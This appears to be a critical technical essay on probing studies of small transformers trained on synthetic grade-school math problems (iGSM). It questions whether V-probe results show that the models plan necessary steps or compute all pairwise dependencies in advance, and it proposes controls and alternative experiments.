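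A better defence is that the network never had to determine in training whether a variable was necessary after writing its full name, because every variable in a training solution is necessary. It had to determine this earlier, when choosing which name to write. If the hidden state at the end of an appended name distinguishes necessary variables from the rest, that information most likely comes from a calculation the network had already made to choose a name.

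This defence is weaker than it seems, because the network writes names piece by piece. After "Define Central High's", it has to choose between Film Studio and Backpack, and the right choice depends on which is necessary and ready to compute. Training therefore also teaches the network to check candidates halfway through a name, when it can attend to every statement. The probe's eight adjustable directions may be enough to redirect that check to whatever name the researchers append, which is a much smaller change than building the check from scratch.

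Appending a name does not give the network more depth. The end marker passes through the same twelve layers as the last token of the question, and in each layer it can use only what earlier positions had produced by the previous layer. A network that can trace a chain after the name therefore has enough layers to trace one of the same length at the end of the question. It may still not do so for every variable at once, which takes more computation than tracing only the named variable's chain.

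The dep probe gives an idea of what the network can compute when given variable names. In question-last problems, the network receives the two names before any question, so it has no reason to favour that pair. Accuracy is still around 99%, about as high as for nece. The network has either worked out the dependencies between all pairs in advance, or it can work out a single one when it receives two names. If it can do the latter, it could presumably also work out whether the query depends on one appended name, so high accuracy for nece would not require a list of necessary variables made in advance.

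However, high accuracy does rule out the possibility that the network can find only its next step and has no way of relating other variables to the query. The researchers choose variables from the whole graph, including those that come last in the solution, so such a network would do badly on most of them.

### Control tasks

The best-known check on probes is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that might succeed by memorizing that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model computed about the word's role in the sentence. To measure how well a probe can memorize, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the corpus to match, and train the same kind of probe on it. Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only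 by memorizing. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity means the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations.

A control task for V-probing would label each of the 120,000 names "necessary" or "unnecessary" at random and keep that label in every problem. Ye and colleagues describe no such test. A related technique, the prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), reached a surprisingly high 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. The paper uses this result to question the assumption behind control tasks that the probe alone is responsible for learning random labels. If it were, it should learn them equally well from any representations. A pretrained model may make memorizing easier by identifying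 each word clearly, so researchers would need to run the control task on the random network as well.

A control task would still do little to show whether the network makes its list before it reads the name. The same variable can be necessary in one problem and unnecessary in the next, so a probe that memorizes a label for each name gains little on the real task. Both imaginary networks could show high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference suits probes that read a finished hidden state, but a V-probe first sends new tokens through the network, which may compute the property only then.

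Control tasks can help detect shortcuts if researchers adapt them to the cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The study therefore trains control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. In iGSM, researchers could shuffle the labels for nece among variables of the same type (stated or derived) whose names appear equally often. If the V-probe did no better than this control, it would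 be relying on those cues.

Researchers could also measure the cues by probing for nece before the model sees the question. In a question-last problem, they would append the variable's name after the statements and before the question. Any accuracy above majority guessing would come from regularities in how the generator builds its problems, and only the improvement after the question could reflect the question itself.

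### Reading the hidden states without another pass

To test directly for a list made in advance, a probe must use only hidden states from before the name. A bilinear probe can do this by computing hᵀWv + b, where h is a hidden state from the question, v is a vector that represents the name, and training sets the matrix W and the constant b. The vector v could be the average of the input embeddings of the name's tokens. The probe can then look up an entry by name without letting the network compute anything further. A full matrix W would have 589,824 weights, and a low-rank version would have far fewer. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, which is a reason to start with a form this simple.

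In question-last problems, any list of necessary variables must be in the hidden states of the question's own tokens, so there are only about ten tokens to search. If a bilinear probe could read the necessary variables from these states, and did much better there than at the end of the statements, that would be good evidence that the network had made the list before any name appeared.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the list might be there in a form that a bilinear probe can't read. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) had this difficulty in a different setting. Its probes predicted the network's later hidden states using only hidden states from the text so far. Even small two-layer neural networks, trained separately for each distance, gave inconclusive results about long-range planning, and the study relied instead on mutual information, a measure of how strongly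 two quantities depend on each other. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict later tokens from earlier hidden states. On general text, its negative control, accuracy fell with distance and at eight tokens ahead was hard to distinguish from guessing by word frequency. Predicting the next tokens would be a poor test for iGSM anyway, because the necessary variables can often come in several valid orders, and the network may have a complete list without having settled on an order.

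Researchers could train the same V-probe but block its appended tokens from attending to the statements, so that it couldn't use them for a fresh calculation. The appended tokens could still attend to one another and to the question, and the problem's own tokens would attend as usual. The first imaginary network could still retrieve its marks from the question's hidden states. The second could search the connections between variables only if it had already copied them into those states.

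The restriction might also reduce accuracy for a network that does have a list. The network may have stored the list as references to the sentences that define the variables, and would then need those sentences to match a name to its entry. Researchers could allow for this by leaving the sentences accessible in the first few layers, where the network would identify the name, blocking them in the rest, and varying the layer at which the block begins. If accuracy were already high with access in only two or three layers, the network would have little room to follow a long chain of dependencies after identifying the name. If accuracy rose gradually as more layers had access, and variables far from the query needed the most layers, the network would probably be tracing the dependencies only after the variable is named.

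## What probes find before the first step is written

If a model encodes which variables its solution will need before it starts writing, a V-probe for nece should separate those variables from the rest once the model has read the whole problem. The table gives the percentage of variables that Ye and colleagues' probes classified correctly at that point.

| Problems | Medium, op 15 | Medium, op 20 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 21 | Hard, op 28 | Hard, op 32 |
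|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-last | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| Question-last, re-asked | 93.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| Question-first | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Question-first, re-asked | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 97.2 |

Ye and colleagues report 99% accuracy on their conference slides, which fits the results for the original questions within the training range. Beyond that range, accuracy falls in the question-last format. Part of the drop may come from the probes, because the researchers trained them on the same range of problems as the models, and problems at op 23 are longer than any in that range.

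The percentages are accuracies for single variables, but a plan has to be right about all of them. Suppose a problem at op 23 has 20 variables and errors fall on them at random. The question-last probe would then classify every variable correctly in only 34% of problems (0.947²⁰). Ye and colleagues found that the model writes a fully correct solution to 76.8% of problems at op 23, and almost none of these solutions contain an unneeded variable. The probe's errors could be concentrated in the problems that the model gets wrong, at four or five errors in each. If they aren't, the model chooses its steps better than the probe's classifications would allow, so either the probe misses some of what the network has computed by the end of the question, or the network finishes choosing the steps while it writes.

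### Guessing "necessary" every time

Ye and colleagues describe the accuracies for all six properties as high compared with majority guessing and with probes on a random network, except on the very hard problems, where the share of correct solutions falls to about 80%. This exception matters for nece because most variables in the hardest medium problems are necessary, so always guessing "necessary" is very accurate.

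Puduppully and colleagues' counts of unneeded statements allow a rough estimate of how often the constant answer "necessary" would be right. At op 23, 60% of their medium problems have no unneeded stated variable. The generator adds an unneeded derived variable only when an unneeded statement uses it, so every variable in these problems is necessary and the constant answer is always right. The other 40% have about 3.4 unneeded stated variables each. The two problems that Ye and colleagues print in full each take seven operations for every six necessary variables, which would give about 20 necessary variables at op 23. The constant answer would then be right for 20 of every 23.4 variables in the 40%, or 85%, and for about 94% of variables overall. Allowing for unneeded derived variables and fewer necessary ones might lower the overall figure to 90%.

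The question-last probe's 94.7% at op 23 is therefore little or no better than answering "necessary" every time. At op 15, where the same calculation gives that constant answer at most about 85%, the probe's 99.8% is a clear success, as is the question-first probe's 99.2% at op 23. Hard problems at op 21 may be more evenly balanced. In the printed example, 18 of the 33 variables are necessary, so always answering "necessary" would score 55%.

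The probe was unlikely to learn this constant answer, since most of its training problems were easier and had more variables to leave out. But the skew in the labels still makes the score hard to interpret. If a tenth of the variables are unneeded, a probe can label half of those as necessary and still score 95%, even though a minimal solution has to omit them. Ye and colleagues do not report accuracy on true and false cases separately for nece, as they do for dep and nece_next.

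*Reasoning as State Transition* gives a theoretical defence of V-probes, showing that a small probe's accuracy falls to chance when the network holds no relevant information. The derivation assumes random labels, half of them true, so it doesn't help here. When nine labels in ten are the same, a probe can score 90% without any information from the network.

Re-asked problems are a better test because changing the question makes the split between necessary and unnecessary variables more even. The easy example has eight variables, so there are eight possible questions and 64 combinations of question and variable. The variable is necessary in 33 of them, so always answering "necessary" would score 52%. Another shortcut is to accept any variable whose name appears outside its own definition. This is right for all eight variables under the original question, but for only 47 of the 64 combinations,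 or 73%, even if a mention in the question counts as an appearance.

The question-last probes, trained only on problems with the original question, still classify 93–96% of variables correctly in re-asked medium problems and 90–92% in hard ones. These results are the best evidence in the table that the probes' predictions depend on the question, and not just on how the generator arranges its problems. They are weaker evidence of a complete plan, because 90% accuracy in a problem with 33 variables means about three mistakes.

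When question-last problems are re-asked about a random variable, accuracy rises with op, while accuracy on the original questions falls. One possible reason is that longer problems have fewer variables outside the generator's necessary part, so a random question is less likely to ask about one of these variables, which no training problem asked about.

### When the question comes first

The question-first probes are more accurate in every column of the table. In a question-first problem, the model can use the question while it reads the statements. If the easy example were in this format, the model would know from the start that the query is Central High's Backpack. The second statement defines Film Studio's School Daypack and ends by mentioning Central High's Film Studio, which shows that Central High has film studios. The model could therefore mark both variables as necessary by the end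 of that statement. The third statement defines Central High's Film Studio as the sum of Dance Studio's School Daypack and Film Studio's Messenger Backpack, so the model could also mark these two by the time it reads the statements that set them to 17 and 13.

A question-last model has only the ten or so tokens of the question in which to sort the variables. Models in both formats have twelve layers, so their chains of computation can be equally long, but a question-first model can sort the variables in parallel at many more token positions.

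Whether the question comes first or last seems to matter most for networks with few layers. Ye and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 1,920 numbers in each hidden state on the hard problems. At op 21, the question-last network solved 71.7% of problems and the question-first network solved 92.1%. At op 32, they solved 27.3% and 53.2%. With twelve layers, the two formats' scores differed by less than three percentage points on either set.

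The probes do better in the question-first format, which is also modest evidence that the network does some of the sorting before the researchers append a name. In both formats, the appended tokens can attend to the question and to every statement. If the network did all of its sorting at those tokens, the order of question and statements should make little difference. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each format, and the models may differ in other ways.

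Higher probe accuracy does not go with shorter solutions. On re-asked hard problems at op 32, the probe misclassifies 8.0% of variables in the question-last model and 2.8% in the question-first model. Yet the models' correct solutions contain almost the same number of unneeded variables, 0.44 and 0.42 on average. If the probe read the list of variables that a model follows when it writes, the question-last model's solutions should contain noticeably more unneeded variables. The two results could still be consistent if most of the probe's additional errors on the question-last model were necessary variables that it classified as unneeded, since such errors would not add any steps.

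### Which step can come next

A list of necessary variables doesn't specify the order in which to compute them. Ye and colleagues claim on their slides that the models mentally perform a topological sort, which means arranging variables so that each comes after its inputs. None of their probes tests for such an arrangement. Instead, the can_next probe classifies whether a variable is ready at a given point in the solution, and the nece_next probe classifies whether it is both ready and necessary.

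The can_next probes are accurate even beyond the training range, at 99.0% for op 23 and 98.9% for op 32 in the question-last format. They also work for variables that the solution will never compute. Among these variables at op 23, the probe correctly classifies 99.2% of those that are ready and 98.2% of those that are not. Determining readiness requires no planning, because the network only has to check whether each of a variable's direct inputs already has a sentence in the solution, whether or not the variable is necessary. Ye and colleagues nevertheless find the result remarkable because people tend to ignore what they do not need.

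The nece_next probes are more directly relevant to how the model chooses a step. True cases are rare. The easy example has seven moments (before the first sentence and after each of the six) and eight variables, or 56 combinations, of which only seven are true. In the larger problems about 8% are true, so a probe that always predicted false would be about 92% accurate, and the true cases should be reported in a separate table.

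| True cases of nece_next recognized (%) | Medium, op 15 | Medium, op 20 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 21 | Hard, op 28 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-last | 99.3 | 96.5 | 93.4 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 90.4 |
| Question-first | 95.9 | 90.8 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 97.8 | 95.7 |

On false cases, both probes are at least 98.7% accurate in every column. At op 23, the question-last probe wrongly accepts 0.9% of the variables that should not come next. Because these variables far outnumber those that should come next, about one in ten of the variables it accepts would be wrong.

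At op 23, the medium question-first model's probes classify 99.2% of variables correctly for nece and 98.5% for can_next, yet the probe for their combination misses 13.3% of the true cases. True cases are so rare that these misses add only about one percentage point to the overall error, and the can_next probe could be making many of the same mistakes and still score 98.5%. The pattern reverses for the hard models, where results are better in the question-first format. Because the effect changes direction, it may have more to do with differences between individual models than with the position of the question.

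These figures also mix readings from before the first step with ones from the middle of the solution, because the researchers chose the moment at random. In a solution with 20 sentences, only one of the 21 possible moments comes before the first step. Accuracy before the first step could therefore be quite different from the average without changing the average much.

Even perfect probe accuracy at every moment would not imply that the model has an order in advance. In the printed hard problem, which is about supermarkets, Ice Cream's Pineapple equals 2 more than Goat Cheese's Grape. The solution computes the grape in its first step, which makes the pineapple ready and necessary from then on, but it does not compute the pineapple until the tenth step. The correct label for nece_next is therefore "true" at nine moments in a row and does not indicate when the solution will compute the pineapple.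 A network could produce a valid minimal solution without settling on an order by repeatedly writing any variable with a true label and then updating the labels.

Researchers could test directly whether the model has already chosen an order at the end of the question. They could have it write its solution by always choosing the most probable token, which makes the result repeatable, and then train a V-probe at the end of the question to predict which of two variables the model will write first. Neither variable should depend on the other, as with Ice Cream's Pineapple and Parmesan Cheese's Grape, because otherwise the probe could predict the order from the dependency alone. A negative result would not be very surprising, because the training solutions follow random valid orders and give the model little reason to choose one early.

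### Knowing what is needed and knowing its value

Before the first step, the correct label for every variable is 23, the code for "not yet computed", so a probe that always gave this answer would score 100%. High accuracy on the known and value probes therefore doesn't show that the model also has the numbers at this point. Ye and colleagues report high accuracy for both probes and conclude that the model remembers what it has and has not computed, which is a claim about results already in the solution.

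In the easy example, a network might work out while reading the question that Central High has 7 film studios. If the value probe detected this 7 before the solution's third sentence, it would be marked wrong. After that sentence, the network can copy the number from the text, where it appears beside the variable's name. So the probe tests whether a network can look up its own written results, which it must already do to use them in later sentences.

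None of the six probes can support Davis's claim that the system computes the entire solution before it begins. Researchers could test this claim by labeling every variable with its true value and training a V-probe at the end of the question. The network of Puduppully and colleagues that answers without written steps suggests they might find many correct values in short problems and far fewer in long ones.

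Identifying the necessary variables can also take a much shorter chain of inferences than computing the answer. In the supermarket problem, the query is School District's Product, and the shortest route to it from Goat Cheese's Grape has three arrows. The query depends on the number of products at Jungle Jim's International Market, which depends on the ice cream there, which depends on the grape. Finding this route is enough to show that the grape is necessary. But another route from the grape to the query has ten arrows, and a network that computed the answer would have to work through all ten in order, because each result enters the next calculation. A network with twelve layers could plausibly complete the list of necessary variables in advance and still be unable to do the arithmetic.

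### Distance from the query, layer by layer

Ye and colleagues also trained V-probes for nece on the hidden states after earlier layers, to see where in the network the information appears. They grouped the necessary variables by distance from the query, from one (the query's direct inputs) to eight. In the main results, which are for a 20-layer network, necessary variables close to the query can be detected in early layers, while those further away can be detected only in later layers. The experiment used at least 73,728 pairs of problem and variable in each case, many more than were used for the other probes, so that each distance would have enough examples.

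The pattern suggests that the network works backwards from the query. In the supermarket problem, Parmesan Cheese's Ingredient is five steps from the query. The network could first find that School District's Product depends on how many Jungle Jim's markets the district has, then that this number depends on The Fresh Market's Ice Cream, and then go through two more variables to reach the Parmesan. If each step took a layer or two, the ice cream would become recognizable several layers before the Parmesan.

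A network could also trace a chain in fewer rounds by combining links. If it had linked every variable to the inputs of its inputs, two steps back, the next round could join two of these links to span four steps, and the round after that could span eight. Ye and colleagues warn that one layer may perform several steps, so tracing a chain of length t does not require t layers. Researchers could distinguish the two methods by checking whether the distance the probes can reach grows by a constant amount from layer to layer or doubles.

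This analysis includes only necessary variables, since an unneeded variable has no distance from the query. A probe that always predicted "necessary" would therefore score 100% at every layer and distance. The probes aren't doing that, because their accuracy varies with distance, but accuracy on necessary variables alone doesn't measure how often a probe would label an unneeded variable necessary. Names may also help at short distances. In the easy example, Central High's Film Studio shares "Central High" with the query, and an early layer could detect that match without tracing any dependencies. Shared names would not explain the results at distances of five or more as well.

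The researchers' comparison of network shapes is also consistent with that conclusion. The question-last network with four layers and 1,920 numbers per hidden state solved 27.3% of hard problems at op 32. A network with 20 layers and only 576 numbers per hidden state, about half as large in total, solved 87.4%. Ye and colleagues argue that written steps can't make up for missing layers, because choosing the first step may itself require several steps of reasoning. That is a good reason for depth to matter, but it doesn't require a complete list, since a network that looked only for its next step would also have to trace a chain from the query to something it can already compute. Extra layers may also help with other parts of the task, such as working out which items belong to a derived total.

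Like the other probes, these read the hidden state after an appended name, so they can't show when the tracing happens. The network may trace backwards from School District's Product before it receives the name "Parmesan Cheese's Ingredient", or forwards from the Parmesan afterwards. The chain has the same five links in either direction, so the probe would need a later layer to recognize the Parmesan than the ice cream.

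## The claim that the model computes every pairwise dependency

The probes for necessary variables require a question, but the dep probe can test a question-last model before any question appears. It classifies whether one named variable, A, depends on another, B. From the results, Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out the dependencies between all pairs of variables, including pairs that no answer needs. They call this a "level-2" skill, one level above writing only the necessary steps. They add that no training solution requires the skill and suggest it may be an early sign of where the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence) comes from. In their conference slides, they write that the models compute these dependencies mentally "but Humans don't".

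The probe accuracies behind the claim are solid. Weaker evidence supports the claims that the skill exceeds what training rewards, that the model uses it to choose its steps, and that people lack it.

### How accurate the pairwise probe is

In the printed supermarket problem from the hard set, the 33 variables form 1,056 ordered pairs (A, B). Tracing the statements shows that A depends on B in 206 of those pairs, or about 20%. Always answering "no" would be right for the other 80% or so, close to the 83% baseline that Ye and colleagues give for dep. In 99 of the 206 true pairs, A isn't necessary for finding the answer.

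The table gives accuracy on true and false pairs separately.

| Accuracy of the dep probe (%) | Medium, op 15 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 21 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-last, true pairs | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Question-last, false pairs | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Question-last, true pairs with A unneeded | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Question-last, false pairs with A unneeded | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
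| Question-first, true pairs | 98.4 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| Question-first, false pairs | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Question-first, true pairs with A unneeded | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Question-first, false pairs with A unneeded | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

Matching names within a sentence could not produce these results. A probe that recognized only direct links would find 46 of the 206 true pairs in the supermarket problem, because the other 160 are connected through at least one more variable. For example, Goat Cheese's Banana, which the answer doesn't need, depends on 16 other variables, and the shortest route from it to one of them, Goat Cheese's Grape, has seven arrows.

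Some false pairs are easy to identify. A variable that equals a plain number depends on nothing, and nothing depends on a variable that no other variable uses. These two rules cover 324 of the 850 false pairs in the supermarket problem, and the other 526 need some tracing.

"Every pair" is only approximately right, because an error rate of about 1% means a dozen wrong pairs in a problem of this size. The accuracies also don't show whether the network had stored the answers or computed them when probed.

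Ye and colleagues count readiness as part of the same skill. In hard question-last problems at op 32, the can_next probe correctly classifies 98.6% of the unneeded variables that are ready and 97.4% of those that are not. But readiness depends only on a variable's direct inputs, which are much easier to check than a chain of dependencies is to trace.

The question-first rows deserve more attention than Ye and colleagues give them. In that format the dep probe reads the model after both the question and the statements, so these results can't support the claim that the model has computed the dependencies before the question appears. They are better evidence, though, that the model processes information it won't need, because it has the question from the start and could skip the sentences irrelevant to it. Yet at op 23, accuracy on true pairs is 97.8% when A is unneeded and 98.1% for all pairs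 together.

### Whether training rewards knowing the dependencies

Ye and colleagues write that all-pairs dependency is not needed to fit the solutions in the training data. In the next sentence, they present it as a skill beyond those needed to fit the training data as a whole. The second claim is much stronger because the training data also contains the problems.

Davis objects to this. He argues that the transformer learns to predict the next token and that the dependencies between variables are probably relevant to that task, so it is not surprising that the network learns them. He does not explain how the dependencies would help or test whether they do.

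The objection holds only if the training loss covers the problem text, which it almost certainly does. Ye and colleagues made their training texts by joining problems and solutions end to end and cutting the result to the size of the context window, and they describe no step that excludes the problems from the loss. In a sequel about training on solutions that contain mistakes and corrections, they considered hiding the mistakes from the loss but found it unnecessary, and they recommend ordinary next-token training.

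If the loss covers the statements, knowing the dependencies helps the network predict them, because the graph has no cycles. In the easy example, the fifth statement begins "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals", and the network has to predict the rest. The first four statements and the hierarchy imply that six of the seven other variables depend on this daypack. None of the six can come next, since the daypack would then depend on itself. The statement can only continue with a number, Film Studio's Messenger Backpack, or a variable that has not appeared yet.

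The sentences defining two of the six excluded variables, the numbers of film studios at the two schools, mention the daypack. To exclude the other four, the network has to follow a chain of dependencies. One of those four is Riverview High's Dance Studio, which the answer doesn't need. So knowing that Riverview High's Dance Studio depends on the daypack helps the network predict the training text, and this is the kind of dependency that Ye and colleagues consider surplus.

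The reduction in loss for each name is small, but it occurs often. If 20 names were equally likely and the dependencies ruled out five, the probability of each remaining name would rise from 1/20 to 1/15, and the loss −log p would fall by about 0.29. A hard problem has up to 28 statements with up to four inputs each, and the network trains on tens of millions of texts.

When the question comes last in the text, dependencies also help to predict it. In problems without unneeded statements, one variable depends on all the others, and the question must be about that variable. In other problems, the dependencies at least narrow the choice. The supermarket problem has six variables that no other variable depends on. These six depend on 17, 16, 14, 3, 0 and 0 others. The question is about the one that depends on 17, although an unneeded variable can also have a long chain of dependencies.

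When the question comes last, working out dependencies early could help even a network trained on solutions alone. Any variable might be needed until the question appears, so it is useful to prepare for several possible questions while reading. Ye and colleagues call some dependencies unnecessary, but these can be identified only once the network has read the question.

The skill might also extend to unneeded variables for a simpler reason. The necessary variables differ from problem to problem, so the network has to learn a way of tracing dependencies that works for any name. It would have to learn something extra to restrict this method to the variables that turn out to matter. If the method also works for Goat Cheese's Banana, that shows the network never learned the restriction, and it needn't have acquired a separate skill.

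Davis is therefore right about the training objective. He is less convincing when he calls the result a weaker version of the well-known finding that transformers learn associations between words. Those associations mostly carry over from one text to the next. A network could use them to identify a school daypack as a kind of backpack, but not to determine whether the number of school daypacks in a film studio depends on the number of film studios at Central High, because the generator sets that dependency anew for each problem. To get 99% of such pairs right, the network has to work them out from the text of each problem.

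None of this proves that the network learned the dependencies because they help predict the statements. Training the same network with a loss that covers only the solutions, then probing it for dep, would test this directly. The question-first format would give the cleanest result, because that loss wouldn't reward tracing anything that doesn't lead to the query. If accuracy on pairs with an unneeded A stayed near 99%, Ye and colleagues would have good evidence of a skill that training didn't reward, apart from the generality that any tracing procedure would have anyway. If accuracy fell sharply, most of the surplus would have come from predicting the problem text.

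Another test would take less compute because it could use the models that Puduppully and colleagues have published, with no new training. Researchers could stop a statement just after "equals" and compare the probabilities the model gives to a forbidden name, which would close a cycle through several links, and an allowed name. The two names should have appeared equally often and recently. If the model gave forbidden names much less probability, it would be using indirect dependencies to predict statements, as Davis's objection requires.

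The remark about AGI also depends on Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the ability to sort out relationships among the things in a text could, after fine-tuning (further training on a new task), help a model discover causes or judge the effect of a change. They did not fine-tune a model for either task. However, the V-probe is a light form of fine-tuning, and it turns a network trained only to continue math problems into an accurate classifier of dependencies. This is good evidence that a small adjustment can put the skill to a new use on the same kind of text, but the study provides no evidence about other kinds.

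### Whether the model uses the dependencies to choose its steps

A network that held a complete table of dependencies could find the variables needed to answer any question by looking up the queried variable's row. In the supermarket problem, the row for School District's Product has 17 entries marked "yes", one for each of the other variables in the solution.

If the new question in a re-asked problem is equally likely to be about any variable, then asking whether a random variable is necessary is almost the same as asking whether one random variable depends on another. The nece and dep probes should then have similar error rates. The table shows both rates on re-asked problems. The dep rates combine true and false pairs, with 17% of the pairs true.

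| Errors on re-asked problems (%) | Medium, op 15 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 21 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-last, dep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Question-last, nece | 6.6 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Question-first, dep | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Question-first, nece | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

In the question-last format, the nece probe makes five to ten times as many errors. Its scores are also less impressive than they look. A randomly chosen question about the supermarket problem would leave about 26 of the 33 variables unneeded, so always answering "unneeded" would score 78%. The probe scores 89.6% on hard problems at op 21. In the easy example, a randomly chosen question divides the variables almost evenly, but this is not typical.

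The two inputs are nearly identical, so the network can't simply be unable to do the harder task. For dep, the researchers might append "Central High's Backpack" and "Film Studio's School Daypack" to the six statements. For nece, they might append the question of how many backpacks Central High has, then "Film Studio's School Daypack". Both texts contain the same two variables in the same order, and the frozen network has the same twelve layers to relate them.

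One difference is in the probes' training data. The dep probe was trained on random pairs, and when the question comes last, re-asked problems give it nothing new because the text before the question is unchanged. The nece probe was trained only on problems with the generator's own question, so it could do well by detecting whether a variable belongs to the group that the generator built around the query. It would then fail when the question moved to a variable in the middle of that group. If so, the hidden states may contain the right answer, while the probe detects something that only coincided with it during training.

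The question-first results count against this as a full explanation. The researchers trained those nece probes on the generator's own questions too, yet on re-asked medium problems the probes make errors nearly as rarely as the dep probes. On hard problems a gap remains, but as a ratio it is only about half the question-last gap. Something about the question-last networks must make the group around the original query easier to mistake for the answer.

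The reason could be that a question-last network can lower its loss by predicting the question while it reads the statements. By the time a re-asked question arrives, the hidden states at the statements may already encode a prediction of the original question and mark the variables it depends on. The network has only a few tokens to correct this. A question-first network doesn't need to predict the question because it reads the new one before the first statement.

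An early guess could explain many of the probe's errors, but not most of the unneeded variables in re-asked solutions, because models that see the question first write about as many.

The lengths of the written solutions suggest that the network selects variables more accurately than the nece probe does. Suppose a hard question-last model had to classify the 26 or so unneeded variables in a re-asked problem like the supermarket one. It would write about 0.3 unneeded variables per solution if it made mistakes as often as the dep probe does on false pairs (about 1.1% of the time), and 2.7 if it made them at the nece probe's overall rate of 10.4%. Ye and colleagues counted 0.34 per solution at op 21.

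This agreement with the pairwise error rate may be partly luck. The count includes only correct solutions, problems differ in size, and the needless steps fall mostly on the original question's chain, which random errors in a table would not do. But an error rate near 10% on the unneeded variables is hard to reconcile with solutions this short, unless the nece probe's errors are mostly in labeling necessary variables as unneeded.

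Two further measurements could separate the explanations. One is to train the nece probe on re-asked problems as well as standard ones. If its accuracy rose to 99%, the information was already in the hidden states and the original probe had learned the wrong cue. The other is to test the dep probe on each variable that the nece probe gets wrong, paired with the query as A. If the dep probe were usually right about those pairs, and the model still computed the unneeded variables in its solution, the model would be able to determine the dependency but would not be using it to choose a step.

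That possibility is plausible, since Ye and colleagues suggest something similar about readiness in their sequel. They argue that before the model has written a variable's name, it may wrongly treat that variable as ready because it is considering many candidates. After writing the name, it focuses on that one variable and can more easily detect a missing input. If dependencies work the same way, a probe that supplies the names would test the network under its most favorable conditions, after the point at which it has to choose. High accuracy for dep is compatible with a network that uses dependencies well, badly or not at all when it picks its next variable, and only interventions on the hidden states could distinguish these cases.

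### The comparison with people

Ye and colleagues cite *The Psychology of Proof* (1994), a book on deductive reasoning by the psychologist Lance Rips, for the view that people reason backwards from the question and often overlook what they don't need. They did not test any people themselves.

Someone who knows the question and wants the answer quickly may plausibly work backwards from it, but psychologists also describe a forward strategy, in which solvers start from the given quantities and compute what follows from them. Experts often work this way on familiar kinds of physics problems. Working forward doesn't produce a table of dependencies either, but it does mean that people, too, sometimes attend to quantities outside a backward chain.

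The comparison also gives people and the model different tasks. When the question comes last, nobody can reason backwards from it while reading the statements. A person who expected a question about any of the quantities might well draw an arrow for each sentence, as Ye and colleagues do in their diagrams. The drawing would show every dependency, needed or not, and anyone could check whether one quantity depends on another by following the arrows. The person does this on paper and the model does it without writing, but that difference concerns memory and speed more than strategy.

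The claim about people also concerns what they do unprompted, whereas the dep probe presents two names. The equivalent test for people would be to ask whether Riverview High's Dance Studio depends on Dance Studio's School Daypack, with the six statements still in view. Most people could presumably answer in a minute or so, even if they had paid no attention to Riverview High before, so a correct answer wouldn't show that they had worked out all 56 pairs in advance.

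Practice also matters, because a person who had solved even a few thousand such problems, far fewer than the models trained on, might develop habits that a beginner lacks, such as noting which quantities many others depend on.

A fair experiment would give people the statements without a question and then ask about random pairs of variables, once with the text in view and once from memory. Accuracy with the text in view would be more comparable to the probe's accuracy, because the network's appended tokens can attend to every statement. To learn what people work out unprompted, researchers could let them solve the problem first and then ask them without warning about variables they had not needed.

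## Whether probe readings predict the model's mistakes

If a model chooses its steps using the information that the probes detect, the probes should misclassify the same variables that the model gets wrong in its solutions. Ye and colleagues tested this and concluded that many of the model's mistakes are systematic and come from errors in its "mental process". They also claim that probing can reveal some mistakes before the model writes its first step. Their data show a clear link between probe errors and written errors, but provide much less evidence that probes can predict mistakes, which is a harder task.

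### Probing the variables that went wrong

The researchers gave each model 4,096 problems at each difficulty and examined two kinds of mistakes. One is a needless step in a correct solution. Solutions to standard problems contain almost no needless steps, so the researchers used re-asked problems, where a solution sometimes computes variables left over from the original question. Suppose the easy example asks how many film studios Central High has. The answer requires three variables, and a solution that also computes Film Studio's School Daypack contains a needless step. The researchers would append that variable's name after the question and check whether the nece probe classifies the variable as necessary.

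The other kind of mistake is the first wrong variable in an incorrect solution. A solution to the easy example that opened with "Define Central High's Film Studio" would be wrong from the start, because that variable is the sum of two others that the solution has not yet computed. For these variables, the researchers used the two readiness probes, can_next and nece_next.

The correct label is "false" for every variable in these tests, so a probe output of "true" matches the mistake in the written solution. The table gives the percentage of variables that the probe classified correctly. A low percentage means that the probe's output usually matched the model's mistake.

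| Probe correct on the model's mistakes (%) | Medium, op 20 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 28 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless steps, nece, question-last | 38.6 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 23.6 |
| Needless steps, nece, question-first | 22.5 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 24.7 |
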